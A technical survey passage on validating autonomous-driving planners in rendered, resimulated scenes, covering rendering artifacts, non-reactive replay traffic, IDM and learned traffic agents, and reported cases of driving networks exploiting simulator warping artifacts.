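Adversarial training acts directly on the features, so it puts pressure on d, but only while the discriminator can find a difference. A discriminator that performs at chance may have failed to keep up with the encoder. After such training, a developer should therefore freeze the encoder and train a new probe from scratch, preferably a larger one, to check whether any difference remains.

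## Closed-loop experiments that change only the rendering

A rendering error matters to a driving test only if it changes how the car drives. To measure this, an experimenter can run one planner through the same scenario several times, changing only the images. Zhao and colleagues ran nearly this experiment to test RECAST, their method for replacing a partly recorded vehicle with a complete, generated one.

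### One planner and two versions of a vehicle

They took nine scenes from the Waymo dataset, chose one vehicle in each as the target and removed every other moving road user. The target either cut in front of the tested car, approached it from the opposite direction or stood still facing it. Each motion had two settings of distance and speed, which gives 9 × 3 × 2 = 54 scenarios.

In each cycle, the planner, GTRS-Dense, received the car's own state and rendered images from three forward-facing cameras, then planned 40 points, 0.1 seconds apart. The simulated car drove to the fifth point, and the renderer drew the next images from there. Each run lasted 32 cycles, or 16 seconds. The runs were deterministic, so random variation could not explain differences between them.

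In one set of runs, the target vehicle was rendered as Street Gaussians had reconstructed it from the log, and in another it was the complete vehicle from RECAST. The background, the starting positions and the target's motion stayed the same. The simulator recorded a collision when the two vehicles' bounding boxes overlapped, and the target's box came from the log in both sets. A van with half its side missing therefore had the same collision shape as a complete van, and only the planner's response to the images could change the outcome.

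Zhao and colleagues also tried vehicles from Asset Harvester and from TRELLIS, the general image-to-3D model that RECAST builds on. They repeated part of the experiment with OmniRe, another splatting method for street scenes. The last column gives each run's shortest predicted time to collision, capped at four seconds and averaged over the runs.

| Background | Target vehicle | Runs without a collision | Shortest time to collision |
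|---|---|---|---|
| Street Gaussians | From the log | 12 of 54 | 0.80 s |
| Street Gaussians | TRELLIS | 33 of 54 | 2.12 s |
| Street Gaussians | Asset Harvester | 30 of 54 | 2.07 s |
| Street Gaussians | RECAST | 34 of 54 | 2.15 s |
| OmniRe | From the log | 19 of 54 | 1.18 s |
| OmniRe | TRELLIS | 32 of 54 | 2.14 s |
| OmniRe | Asset Harvester | 33 of 54 | 2.12 s |

With RECAST's vehicles, the share of collision-free runs rose from 22.2% to 63.0%, a difference of 40.7 percentage points. To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers recalculated the difference 200,000 times, each time drawing nine scenes at random from the original nine, with repeats allowed. They kept each scene's six runs together because runs on the same street are not independent. The middle 95% of the results lay between 25.9 and 55.6 points. Nine scenes are few for this method, so the interval is probably somewhat too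 narrow, but it is far from zero. It accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of scenes, and another planner might respond differently.

Almost all of the improvement came from having a complete vehicle, and the choice of generator mattered little. All five combinations with generated vehicles had between 30 and 34 collision-free runs, and RECAST's extra training on real vehicles produced one more such run than plain TRELLIS.

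Image scores would not have predicted the results for the two kinds of log vehicle. The planner avoided a collision in seven more runs with OmniRe's vehicles than with those of Street Gaussians, although OmniRe's had a slightly worse FID on pictures of the target alone (197 against 194).

### No real drive to compare with

Nobody drove the 54 scenarios on a real road, so the correct number of collisions is unknown. If a real car with this planner would avoid a collision in 34 of them, the log vehicles made the planner look far more dangerous than it is. If it would avoid a collision in only 20, the complete vehicles made it look too safe. The results with complete vehicles are probably closer to the truth, since real cars have all their sides. But a generated car may be cleaner and easier to recognise than a real one in glare or drizzle. *Cam2Sim* (2026), covered in a later section, compares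 closed-loop runs with real drives.

Fewer collisions are not evidence of fidelity in themselves. A renderer that painted every vehicle bright orange might reduce collisions too.

The car crashed far less often with RECAST's vehicles than with the log vehicles, but it covered only slightly more of the remaining route (17.6% versus 16.8%). This would fit a planner that avoided the target mostly by slowing down or stopping rather than by driving around it.

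Removing the other moving road users made the comparison cleaner but the streets less realistic. In ordinary traffic, several vehicles and pedestrians could be incomplete at once. The target also followed a fixed path and speed whatever the tested car did, a limitation discussed in the next section.

The experiment is evidence that artifacts affect driving, but not that the planner exploited them. The planner was fixed, so it could not learn from the simulator, and the artifacts lowered its score.

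### Similar plans on real and rendered frames

*NeuroNCAP* found much smaller effects. In the comparison described earlier, UniAD and VAD planned about equally accurate paths from the real and rendered frames of 14 nuScenes sequences. The table gives the average distance between the planned path and the human's over the first one, two and three seconds:

| Model | Input | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
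| UniAD | Real | 0.44 m | 0.75 m | 1.16 m |
| UniAD | Rendered | 0.47 m | 0.80 m | 1.24 m |
| VAD | Real | 0.43 m | 0.71 m | 1.01 m |
| VAD | Rendered | 0.44 m | 0.76 m | 1.16 m |

The largest increase was 0.15 m. The share of plans that would have led to a collision within three seconds also hardly changed, going from 0.21% to 0.24% for UniAD and from 0.11% to 0.08% for VAD.

However, two plans can be equally far from the human's path but on opposite sides of it, so similar errors can hide a change in the plan. *FlowSim* (Wu, Marcos-Ramiro and colleagues, 2026) compared the plans directly. On 3,858 nuScenes frames, UniAD's plans from real images and from SplatAD renderings were 0.31 m apart on average over three seconds and 0.64 m apart at the end. TransFuser, another end-to-end model, was tested with OmniRe renderings, and its plans were 0.61 m apart on average over four seconds and 1.60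 m apart at the end.

Suppose rendering moves every point of a plan by 0.31 m, at right angles to an existing error of 1.16 m. The new error is

$$\sqrt{1.16^2+0.31^2}\approx 1.20\ \text{m}$$

so a change of 31 cm in the plan adds only 4 cm to the reported error. The small increases in *NeuroNCAP* are therefore compatible with larger changes in what the models planned. Wu and colleagues propose a simulator that needs no rendering, so a large gap helps their case. Their figures also include whatever difference ordinary camera noise would cause between two real images.

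### NeuroNCAP's closed-loop tests

In closed loop, the same researchers set up the tested car and another vehicle to collide after about four seconds if neither changed course. The other vehicle was stationary in the lane, approaching head-on or crossing from the side. They ran each scenario 100 times with small random changes to that vehicle's position, angle and speed.

The driving model UniAD crashed in 88.6% of runs, and VAD in 92.5%. An extra step that pushes the planned path away from predicted obstacles reduced UniAD's crash rate to 68.7% and VAD's to 50.7%.

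Bad rendering could explain the crashes if the models had failed to detect the other vehicle, so the researchers checked. When the vehicle was 5 to 15 m away, the models detected it in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the scenario. The researchers also built a simple controller that took the detections from UniAD or VAD and braked when an object lay less than two seconds ahead. Here are the collision rates for a stationary vehicle, without the extra step:

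| Source of detections | The model's own plan | Simple braking rule |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 87.8% | 9.6% |
| VAD | 96.2% | 6.0% |

The braking rule avoided most collisions using the models' own detections from rendered images. The researchers attributed the collisions to the planners' having had too little exposure to such dangerous situations, not to the renderer.

For stationary vehicles, this is a strong argument, though it doesn't entirely rule out the renderer as a cause. UniAD and VAD plan from learned internal features, and an artifact could distort those features even if the detector still found the vehicle. The standard for a correct detection was also lenient, because a box counted if it overlapped the true box at all or if its centre was within 2 m of the true centre. In the head-on and crossing scenarios, the car crashed every time under the braking rule, so the rule gives no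 such evidence there. The researchers also had no second renderer or real runs to compare the crash rates against.

### Why both results can hold

The two studies used very different views of other vehicles. In *NeuroNCAP*'s comparison of frames, the cameras and traffic followed their recorded paths. For the closed-loop tests, the researchers chose target vehicles that had been recorded at close range and from the necessary angles, and they filled in missing sides by mirroring. Those vehicles resembled RECAST's complete ones more than the fragments in the Street Gaussians runs. Zhao and colleagues moved each target to expose sides the log had not recorded. However, *NeuroNCAP* reports artifacts on very close objects and far from the recorded path, and Zhou and colleagues note that the method's design doesn't specifically address extrapolated views.

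*NeuroNCAP*'s closed-loop tests also left little room for rendering to raise the crash rate. Without the extra step, UniAD crashed in 98.4% of the head-on runs, so poor rendering could have added at most 1.6 percentage points.

A third reason is that the studies measured different things. An average over thousands of mostly uneventful frames changes little if a few plans change a lot, but a single changed plan can determine whether the car crashes. If a car would pass an obstacle with 0.2 m to spare, moving its path 0.31 m toward the obstacle causes a crash.

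The studies suggest that good renderings of well-recorded vehicles near the recorded path change plans modestly, while incompletely rendered vehicles can change the outcome of a whole run. Because the studies used different planners, datasets and renderers, we can't say exactly when rendering flaws become serious enough to change the outcome.

### How one artifact changes the next view

Suppose a van is incomplete in the reconstruction and the planner fails to brake for it. A car that travels at 10 m/s and replans every half second will be 5 m closer when it next plans. The van then fills more of the image and may show more of the side missing from the recording, so the planner is more likely to make the same mistake again. By the time it brakes, there may be too little room to stop. Zhao and colleagues point out that this feedback makes it hard to tell whether the planner or the renderer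 caused a crash.

A simple model shows when such errors die out and when they grow. Let yₙ be the car's sideways distance, in metres, from the recorded path at cycle n. On real images, the planner would remove a fraction k of this distance in each cycle. The renderings push the car away by b metres per cycle on the path itself, and by a further g metres for every metre it has already strayed:

$$y_{n+1}=(1-k+g)\,y_n+b$$

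If g is smaller than k, the distance settles at b/(k − g). With k = 0.3 and b = 0.06 m, the car settles 0.2 m from the path if the rendering is equally good everywhere (g = 0), and 0.6 m from it if g = 0.2. If g = 0.35, the planner's corrections are too small to stop the drift, and a car that starts on the path is 4.5 m away after 32 cycles.

These three renderers are indistinguishable on the recorded path because each pushes the car by 6 cm per cycle. Comparing real and rendered frames there measures b but not g, so two simulators with the same score on recorded views can produce very different drives.

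The value of g can also be negative, if artifacts make the planner steer back towards the recorded path. The planner then recovers better in simulation than it would on the road, and the test overstates its safety. Real planners aren't linear, and artifacts can appear suddenly, such as when a missing side comes into view, so the model illustrates the mechanism but can't predict a particular run.

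Errors can also build up in the planner's memory. UniAD, unlike the single-frame TransFuser, combines features from earlier frames with the current one. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, UniAD's plans moved by 0.31 m when only the current frame was rendered, and by 0.61 m when the earlier frames were rendered too. The cameras followed the log in both cases, so the car's position can't explain the increase. A simulated run that starts with real frames may therefore look more accurate at first than it does later, even if the car never leaves the recorded path.

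Error can also grow when every image is perfect, because a planner's own mistakes can carry it into unfamiliar positions. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that three policies had very similar open-loop errors in a splatting simulator, but UniAD's closed-loop error became much larger as the prediction reached further ahead.

A tester could separate the first effect of an artifact from its later consequences by replaying a run. They would save the camera positions from a collision-free run with a complete vehicle, render the incomplete vehicle from the same positions, and record the planner's output without letting it steer. This would show when the plan first changed and by how much. Comparing that change with the outcome of a closed-loop run would show how much the feedback added.

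### Replacing the whole renderer

Other experiments replaced every image rather than one vehicle. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a model that generates video from a first camera frame and a simplified map of the scene. NVIDIA ran four policy configurations through 501 scenes in AlpaSim, once with this model and once with NuRec, and kept the traffic and vehicle physics the same. The configurations ranked in the same order by collision and off-road rates both times.

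NVIDIA calls this direct evidence that the video model is a faithful proxy for the real world. That conclusion depends on treating NuRec as a stand-in for reality. The company justifies this by noting that it counted incidents only within 4 m of the recorded path, where it considers NuRec reliable. But 4 m is more than a lane's width, and in the CARLA comparison described earlier, most of the loss in image quality came within the first metre or two. Also, three of the four configurations were the same policy with four, two and one cameras, so most reasonable simulators would probably rank those three in that order.

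NVIDIA also saved the paths from these runs and rendered each one with both simulators. For paths close to the recorded one, the two simulators had similar Fréchet video distances, a version of FID for video. NuRec's score worsened rapidly as the average distance from the recorded path increased, while the video model's stayed much steadier. Like FID, this score doesn't measure whether the generated street matched the real one.

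In *DecoupleGS*, Li, Ni and colleagues (2026) ran UniAD on real images and on renderings from four simulators. Even without feedback, the choice of renderer clearly affected UniAD's average distance from the reference path, which was 0.76 m on real images, 0.82 m in DecoupleGS, 0.94 m in HUGSIM, 1.02 m in OASim and 1.15 m in RealEngine. In closed loop, its driving score, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.884 in DecoupleGS, 0.748 in OASim and 0.682 in RealEngine.

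Li and colleagues present the high closed-loop score as a strength of their simulator. As evidence, the score has the same weakness as a low collision count, because without a real drive there is no way to tell whether 0.884 or 0.682 is closer to the truth. DecoupleGS's better match to real frames is some evidence in its favor, but only for views where a real image exists.

### Rendering the shifted views before the test

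*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) avoids a long feedback loop by reducing the test to two steps and rendering all the images in advance. In the first step, the planner receives a real frame and plans four seconds ahead. A simple simulation that represents vehicles as boxes carries out the plan and scores it for safety, progress and comfort.

For the second step, the researchers use Gaussian splatting to render views around the place the human driver had reached after four seconds. The viewpoints are 0.5 m apart sideways, up to 2 m on either side, and 5 m apart along the road. The planner makes a new four-second plan from each view, and the simulation scores it in the same way. If s₁ is the score from the first step and s₂,ᵢ the score from view i, the final score is

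$$S=s_1\,\frac{\sum_i w_i\,s_{2,i}}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\exp\!\left(-\frac{d_i^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),\qquad \sigma^2=0.1$$

where dᵢ is the distance in metres between view i and the end of the planner's first path. A view 0.1 m from that point has a weight of 0.95, one 0.4 m away has 0.45, and one a metre away has less than 0.01. The second score therefore depends mainly on the views nearest to where the planner was heading. Because the viewpoints are 5 m apart along the road, the nearest one can still be up to 2.5 m ahead of that point or behind it.

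Cao and colleagues compared scores from their two-step test with scores from full closed-loop runs in nuPlan, an existing planning simulator. Across 83 planners, the correlation with the nuPlan scores was 0.89 (R² = 0.8) for the two-step test and 0.83 (R² = 0.7) for the first step alone. The two-step test called the planner an average of 13 times per scenario, compared with 80 times for an eight-second nuPlan run.

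This correlation supports the scoring method but can't validate the rendering. The 83 planners received the exact positions of other road users and a detailed map, and none of them used camera images, so the rendering couldn't have affected the correlation. nuPlan is also a simulator, and Cao and colleagues say they don't claim a correlation with real driving.

They tested the rendering separately with Latent TransFuser, a camera-based planner trained only on real images. The first column gives its accuracy in labelling road, pavement and vehicles on a top-down map, and the second gives its driving score, both out of 100.

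| Images | Map accuracy | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Real, recorded position | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| Rendered, recorded position | 37.6 | 61.0 |
| Rendered, shifted position | 36.9 | 44.2 |

At the recorded position, rendering reduced map accuracy considerably but the driving score only slightly. Moving to the shifted positions lowered the driving score considerably but map accuracy only slightly. The researchers infer that the unfamiliar positions, not the rendering artifacts, lowered the driving score.

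Their results for a planner that received only the car's own state and past motion, with no images, support this. Between the first and second steps, its score for avoiding collisions fell from 93.2 to 77.2, and its score for keeping to the lane fell from 83.5 to 40.8. Latent TransFuser's scores fell by similar amounts, from 96.2 to 77.7 and from 94.2 to 45.4. Artifacts can't have affected a planner that received no images, so the harder starting positions could account for most of Latent TransFuser's decline as well.

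The researchers had no real images from the shifted positions to compare with the renderings, so artifacts may still have contributed. They had also removed scenes with water droplets or lens flare, and reconstructions that looked poor.

Pseudo-simulation can't measure how rendering errors compound. Every planner receives images from the same fixed set, which makes comparisons fair and lets a tester inspect the images beforehand. But the planner receives rendered images only in the second step, and the test ends with the plans it makes from them. If an artifact changes one of those plans, the planner never receives the view that plan would have led to.

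## Road users that do not react

Even with perfect rendered images, a resimulated drive could differ from a real one because the other road users might not respond to the tested car. A log-replay actor follows its recorded path and timing, whatever the tested car does. NVIDIA's NuRec replays every moving object this way by default, and a user has to enable editing to change any of them.

Suppose the recorded car drove at 15 m/s with another car 20 m behind its bumper at the same speed. In the simulation, the tested car slows to 10 m/s, perhaps out of caution near a parked lorry. The replayed follower continues at 15 m/s, so the gap shrinks by 5 m every second. The follower hits the tested car after 4 seconds if the tested car slowed instantly, or after 5 seconds if it took two seconds to slow down. A real driver would have had plenty of time to ease off. In their paper on *SimNet*, a traffic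 simulator from the ride-hailing company Lyft, Bergamini, Ye and colleagues (2021) report that under replay even slight braking can lead to an unrealistic collision from behind.

If the run continues after the impact, the replayed car drives through the tested one. With both cars 4.5 m long, they overlap for 1.8 seconds before the replayed car comes out in front.

### What a fault rule can repair

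Some benchmarks avoid penalising the tested car for collisions it didn't cause. nuPlan, described in *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024), multiplies a scenario's score by 0, 0.5 or 1 depending on the tested car's at-fault collisions. *NAVSIM* (2024), which scores four-second plans against replayed traffic, has a similar rule. Both benchmarks generally apply no penalty when another vehicle hits the tested car from behind, so the collision in the example would not lower its score.

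A fault rule doesn't make replayed vehicles react, however, and it doesn't excuse the tested car from every collision that replay causes. Suppose the human driver merged well ahead of a van, and the tested car begins the same merge two seconds later, when the van is closer. A real van driver might slow down to make room, but the replayed van doesn't. If the tested car touches the van's side while changing lanes, the tested car would probably be at fault under the rule.

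The rule can also hide real mistakes. If a car brakes hard for no reason on a motorway and is hit from behind, the collision doesn't count against it. *NAVSIM* acknowledges that its rule gives little weight to what is behind the car. It suggests that this may partly explain why a planner with only a wide front view scored 83.8 out of 100, almost as high as the 84.0 of a planner with cameras all around.

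Replay can also make a driving system look too good. If a driver in the log braked to let the human driver merge, the replayed driver brakes at the same moment even if the tested car cuts in more sharply. Bergamini and colleagues ran one learned planner with replayed traffic and with traffic that could react. Error counts differed significantly in two categories, rear collisions and passiveness, and some of the rear collisions under replay were false alarms. The team also found that the planner wrongly used the motion of other cars as a cue for its own actions, a fault that is hard to detect under replay. For example, a planner that waits at a green light until nearby cars move will pull away under replay, because those cars leave at their recorded time. If the cars can react to the planner, they may wait for it too.

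### A wrong score and a clue for the policy

Replay can make the score wrong, and it can give the policy evidence that other road users don't react to it. Either can happen without the other. In the example, a car with only front cameras never senses the follower, so it gets no such evidence before the collision. A car with a rear camera might slow down, detect the follower closing to 5 m without braking, and speed up again. There is no collision and the score may be right, but the policy has detected behavior it would rarely encounter on a real road.

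This evidence appears only once the tested car's position or timing differs from the recording by enough that a real driver would have responded. As long as the tested car is where the recorded car was at each moment, the replayed traffic behaves correctly, because the recorded drivers were responding to a car in that place. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *ReactSim-Bench* that replay is the closest match to real behaviour in that case. Small departures may also produce no evidence, since few drivers react when the car ahead is 20 cm further left.

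When the evidence appears, it can be strong. Suppose 95% of real drivers in the follower's position would brake before the gap fell to 8 m, while the replayed follower never does. A detector that labels a case simulated whenever the follower fails to brake would be right in 95% of real cases and all simulated ones, for an accuracy of 97.5% if the two were equally common. By comparison, the detector in the earlier example of blurred foliage needed 100 independent frames to reach 84%.

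The policy needs a few frames to detect that the follower isn't braking, because a single frame shows only a short gap. Whether it learns to act on this depends on its training. The next section covers policies trained with replayed traffic.

### Traffic that follows a rule

The usual replacement for replay is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a car-following rule that Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published in 2000. It computes a vehicle's acceleration from its speed v, the gap s to the vehicle ahead, and the rate Δv at which it is closing that gap:

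$$\dot v=a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right],\qquad s^*=s_0+vT+\frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

Here v₀ is the speed the driver would choose on an empty road, s₀ the smallest acceptable gap, T the driver's preferred time gap, a the maximum acceleration and b a comfortable rate of braking. The desired gap s* grows when the vehicle is gaining on the one ahead. If the actual gap is much shorter than s*, the last term in the brackets dominates and the vehicle brakes.

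To apply this to the follower, let v₀ = 20 m/s, s₀ = 2 m, T = 1 s, a = 1 m/s² and b = 2.25 m/s². While both cars drive at 15 m/s, the desired gap is 17 m and the follower's acceleration is close to zero. When the tested car slows to 10 m/s, the desired gap rises to 42 m and the follower brakes at 3.7 m/s². It eventually settles about 12 m behind the tested car at the same speed, without a collision.

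In nuPlan, IDM vehicles start from their recorded positions and speeds and then follow the centre of their lane. Karnchanachari and colleagues say this reduces false collisions and lets scenarios run longer. They still replay pedestrians and cyclists, whose behaviour they consider too hard to model. A pedestrian who crossed just after the recorded car passed could therefore walk into the side of the tested car if it drives more slowly.

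HUGSIM uses replay only in some of its easy scenarios. Its IDM vehicles need a detailed map, which only one of its four datasets provides together with camera images. On the other three, Zhou and colleagues let ordinary vehicles drive in a set direction at constant speed, so in the follower example such a vehicle would hit the tested car just as a replayed one would. HUGSIM's aggressive vehicles do react, but by predicting where the tested car is going and choosing a path that brings them as close to it as possible while trying to avoid other road users.

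IDM vehicles also behave unrealistically. They respond to the vehicle ahead but can't swerve or overtake. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) shows one at a junction that stays on its lane's centre line and cuts into the tested car's path, where a human would probably have moved aside. Another always takes the right of way, as if the tested car weren't there. While the tested car is still on its recorded path, replayed traffic would not reveal the simulation, but vehicles that always keep to the centre of their lane could.

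### Traffic learned from recordings

Learned traffic agents are networks trained on recorded motion. At each step, the network takes in the map and the recent movements of all nearby road users, including the tested car, and predicts how the other vehicles will move. The simulator moves them, adds the tested car's new position and repeats the process. The network can therefore produce lane changes and swerves that IDM can't.

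Zhang and colleagues tested how well such agents respond. In each of 2,636 nuPlan scenarios, they gave the tested car a new eight-second path that differed from the log in direction, sideways position or timing. They chose paths that would cause trouble under replay, but only trouble that other drivers could reasonably avoid. The table gives the average number of other vehicles per scenario that hit the tested car and were at fault, along with three measures of implausible motion.

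| Traffic | At-fault vehicles per scenario | Off the road | Infeasible acceleration | Infeasible steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 0.98 | 0.18% | 0.16% | 2.51% |
| CTG | 0.62 | 2.95% | 10.87% | 7.08% |
| VBD | 0.23 | 1.03% | 0.01% | 0.18% |
| MTR | 0.15 | 2.67% | 0.64% | 14.29% |
| SMART | 0.14 | 0.68% | 9.74% | 4.83% |
| TrajTok | 0.14 | 0.61% | 3.23% | 3.93% |

The best agents avoided about 86% of the collisions that replay caused. The researchers selected the scenarios for conflict, so the figure for replay is a poor guide to ordinary test runs. But the remaining collisions show that learned agents can also drive into a car that a human would have avoided.

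Some agents also moved in ways that real vehicles can't. SMART, which builds each path from a set of short movements, had a 9.74% rate of infeasible acceleration, compared with 0.16% for replay. The recorded vehicles also failed some of the steering checks, probably because of tracking errors, so small differences in the steering results mean little.

A model that imitated the log well did not always react well to the tested car. SMART averaged 0.01 collisions per scenario when it controlled every vehicle, including the tested car, and 0.14 when the tested car followed its own path. Part of the increase comes from the paths, which were deliberately awkward. But a model that controls every vehicle can also coordinate them, because the tested car will do what the model predicts. In a real test, the model has to respond to a car that may do something else.

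A reactive vehicle may also look worse than a replayed one, because its new path can expose sides that the log did not record. Li and colleagues note that the new path can also produce errors in how the vehicle is lit.

### The same planners in different traffic

Peng and colleagues ran one learned planner, Diffusion-Planner, on difficult nuPlan scenarios with several kinds of traffic. The tested car's collision rate was 1.53% with replay, 2.33% with IDM and 1.45% with their own learned agents. Making the traffic reactive therefore didn't reliably reduce collisions, and the rate differed more between the two kinds of reactive traffic than between replay and the learned agents. Peng and colleagues report no margin of error for these rates.

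The researchers then compared eight planners, and the recorded human drive, in IDM traffic and in their learned traffic. These planners receive the positions of other road users directly, so rendering can't have affected the results. Here are some of the scores, out of 100:

| Driver | Random scenarios, IDM | Random scenarios, learned | Hard scenarios, IDM | Hard scenarios, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
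| Recorded human drive | 75.9 | 94.3 | 68.8 | 85.9 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 91.6 | 90.6 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| Diffusion-Planner (learned) | 83.2 | 88.5 | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 78.9 | 85.0 | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| RasterModel (learned) | 68.6 | 66.3 | 52.4 | 51.1 |

On the hard scenarios, PDM-Closed beat Diffusion-Planner by 6.4 points in IDM traffic but lost by 8.4 in learned traffic, so a developer choosing between them would pick a different planner depending on the traffic model. Peng and colleagues argue that rule-based planners benefit from simple IDM traffic, and PDM-Closed does use IDM in its own planning. But learned planners could also have an advantage in traffic generated by a similar network trained on similar recordings. Without real drives for comparison, it is impossible to tell from the scores which ranking is right.

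In these runs the human's car was also replayed from the log and couldn't respond when the IDM vehicles departed from it, so the low score in IDM traffic doesn't mean that the human drove badly. The learned traffic probably stayed closer to the log, partly because the simulator replayed all vehicles except those most likely to interact with the tested car. The human's higher score in learned traffic is therefore weak evidence that the learned agents react well.

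*NAVSIM* found a much smaller effect, but it measured something different, namely how well its score for four-second plans predicted the results of 15-second closed-loop runs. Across 151 planners and 396 scenarios, switching the closed-loop traffic from replay to IDM hardly changed the correlation. But a correlation across planners can stay the same even if every score shifts, and two particular planners can swap ranks without changing it much.

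Whether simulated traffic reacts also makes a small difference when the simulation is used for training. In *SimScale* (2025), a planner trained with reactive traffic scored 44.4, compared with 43.7 for one trained with non-reactive traffic.

### Why developers still use replay

Li Auto uses replay for its standard tests to make them as reproducible as possible. It uses simulated agents for complex interactions and rare events that its logs don't cover well, such as cut-ins, near misses and emergency braking. These agents include both IDM vehicles and vehicles driven by a neural network. Each vehicle in its simulator has a recorded path and a simulated one, and a driving model can take over from the recording at a chosen point.

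Replay gives two versions of the driving software exactly the same traffic. If other road users react, even deterministically, a small difference between the versions can change the traffic, and a tester may struggle to tell whether the software or the traffic caused a different result. Replayed vehicles also move as the real ones did, which no traffic model can guarantee.

These advantages are greatest when both versions stay close to the recorded motion. If the new version drives more cautiously than the human did, more of the replayed cars behind it will fail to slow down, and replay may penalise it for a change that would make it safer on the road. A tester can look for such cases by repeating the failed runs with reactive actors. If a crash no longer happens, the result depends on how the other driver behaves, and the tester has to judge which behaviour is more realistic. The tester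 should also repeat a sample of the successful runs to find any that the car passed because a replayed driver made room for it.

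## Policies trained on resimulated logs: reported cheating and what remains untested

Two companies have reported that a driving policy learned to use simulation artifacts. Both made their simulated images by warping recorded camera frames, a simpler technique than NeRF or Gaussian splatting. Developers now also train policies in scenes built with Gaussian splatting. The main published accounts of that work don't mention this behaviour, but their experiments would probably not have revealed it.

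### A lane-keeping network that changed lanes

PilotNet is an NVIDIA research network that takes images from one front camera and outputs a path for the car to follow. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes how the team trained it on human driving. People rarely drift far from the middle of a lane, so the team added copies of the recorded frames, warped to look as if the car had moved sideways or turned. The correct output for a warped frame was a path that led back to the human driver's path.

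The warping treated the world as a flat plane. Points below the horizon moved sideways in proportion to how far below it they were in the image, and points above it did not move. This is right for the road surface but wrong for anything standing on it. The foot of a lamp post moves with the road, but the part level with the horizon doesn't, so the post leans. If the camera is H metres above the road and moves s metres sideways, the angle of lean is arctan(s/H), however far away the post is. With H = 1.5 m, a shift of half a metre makes every post lean by about 18 degrees towards the side the camera moved to. A network could work out the correct path from any upright object and ignore the lane markings.

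The team tested new versions in its Augmented Resimulator. As the simulated car moved, the resimulator warped the nearest recorded frame in the same way. The main score was the mean distance between failures, where a failure meant that a wheel touched the edge of the lane. At first this score matched performance on the road. In mid-2019 it was still rising, but the real car had become less stable.

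The first sign of cheating was found by chance. Some test recordings included lane changes by the human driver, and networks trained only to stay in their lane reproduced those changes perfectly, even though nothing on the road called for them. A simulated car that stayed in its lane would have received increasingly distorted images as the recorded car moved into the next one, whereas following the human driver kept the distortion small.

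Bojarski and colleagues concluded that they had inadvertently trained the network to choose paths that minimised the distortion. The network learned this from the warped training images, in which the distortion predicted the correct path, not by trial and error in the resimulator. The developers then strengthened the effect by keeping design changes that raised the resimulator score. Choosing policies by a simulated benchmark can therefore favour those that exploit the simulator, even if none of them trained in it.

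### Measuring the effect with two drives

To test for the problem, the team drove the same route on New Jersey's Garden State Parkway twice in the same lane, once close to its left edge and once close to its right edge. They then ran the network in a resimulation of each drive. A network guided by the road should take the same position in the lane both times, while one guided by distortion should follow the human to the left and then to the right. The team's score for this, "model affinity to perturbation artifacts" (MAPA), is

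$$\mathrm{MAPA}=\frac12\left|\frac{y_L-\bar y}{h_L}+\frac{y_R-\bar y}{h_R}\right|$$

Here y_L and y_R are the network's average distances from the lane centre in the two resimulations, ȳ is their mean, and h_L and h_R are the human's distances. Distances to the left are positive. Suppose the human drove 0.4 m left of centre and then 0.4 m right of it, and the network drove 0.3 m left and then 0.1 m right. The score is 0.5, or 50%. The network's constant tendency to drive 0.1 m too far left cancels out, as it should, because it is unrelated to artifacts.

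Networks trained on human paths and tuned for a high resimulator score often had MAPA scores above 50%. The team then trained the network to output a path along the lane's centre instead of the human's path, using lane edges that people had marked in the recordings. The scores fell below 5%.

A simple model shows why this helped. In a training image, let h be the human's distance from the lane centre and s the artificial shift. The distortion reveals s. If the target is the human's path, the network has to correct exactly s, so the distortion gives it the whole answer. If the target is the lane centre, it has to correct h + s, and the distortion contains no information about h. Suppose the network can read s perfectly from the distortion and can estimate h + s from the lane markings with an error of standard deviation ν. If h has standard deviation σ, the best linear combination of the two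 cues gives the distortion a weight of

$$w=\frac{\nu^2}{\sigma^2+\nu^2}$$

and the lane markings a weight of 1 − w. In a resimulation, such a network would settle at a fraction w of the human's distance from the centre, so w is also its MAPA score. Bojarski and colleagues give 20 cm as the typical value of σ for their drivers. If the network could locate the lane to within 5 cm, w would be 6%, close to what the team measured. With an error of 10 cm, it would be 20%.

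The remedy therefore works only if the human drivers wandered within the lane. If every recording had followed the exact centre, σ would be zero and the distortion alone would again be enough to determine the answer. The remedy also needs a lane centre that people can mark, which a junction may not have.

The team observed the effect even on synthetic images of a flat world, where no object leans. The network must have used subtler traces of the warping there, and the researchers say networks can learn from pixel-level effects that people can't see. Removing visible artifacts may therefore not be enough. However, the paper gives no before-and-after figures for driving on the road, and reports only that affected networks drove poorly and those trained on lane centres drove very well. Lane-centre labels could also have improved the driving by being more consistent than human paths. The fall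 in the MAPA score is better evidence about exploitation, because the two drives differed mainly in where the human had driven.

### comma.ai's simulator and its replacement

Goff and colleagues' simulator at comma.ai used an estimated depth map instead of a flat plane, so it could keep upright objects roughly upright. To limit the remaining artifacts, the company typically kept the car within 4 m of its recorded position. This limit is most restrictive in the direction of travel. At 10 m/s, a car would reach it after falling 0.4 seconds behind the human driver.

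The policy drove in this simulator and learned to copy the actions of a second model, which was also given images and positions from several seconds later in the recording and planned a path to where the human would be. The correct action therefore depended on how far the simulated car had strayed from the recorded path, and the policy could infer that distance from the artifacts. Goff and colleagues report that it did, but they mention this only briefly in a list of limitations and don't measure how much it changed the driving, so PilotNet remains the better-documented case.

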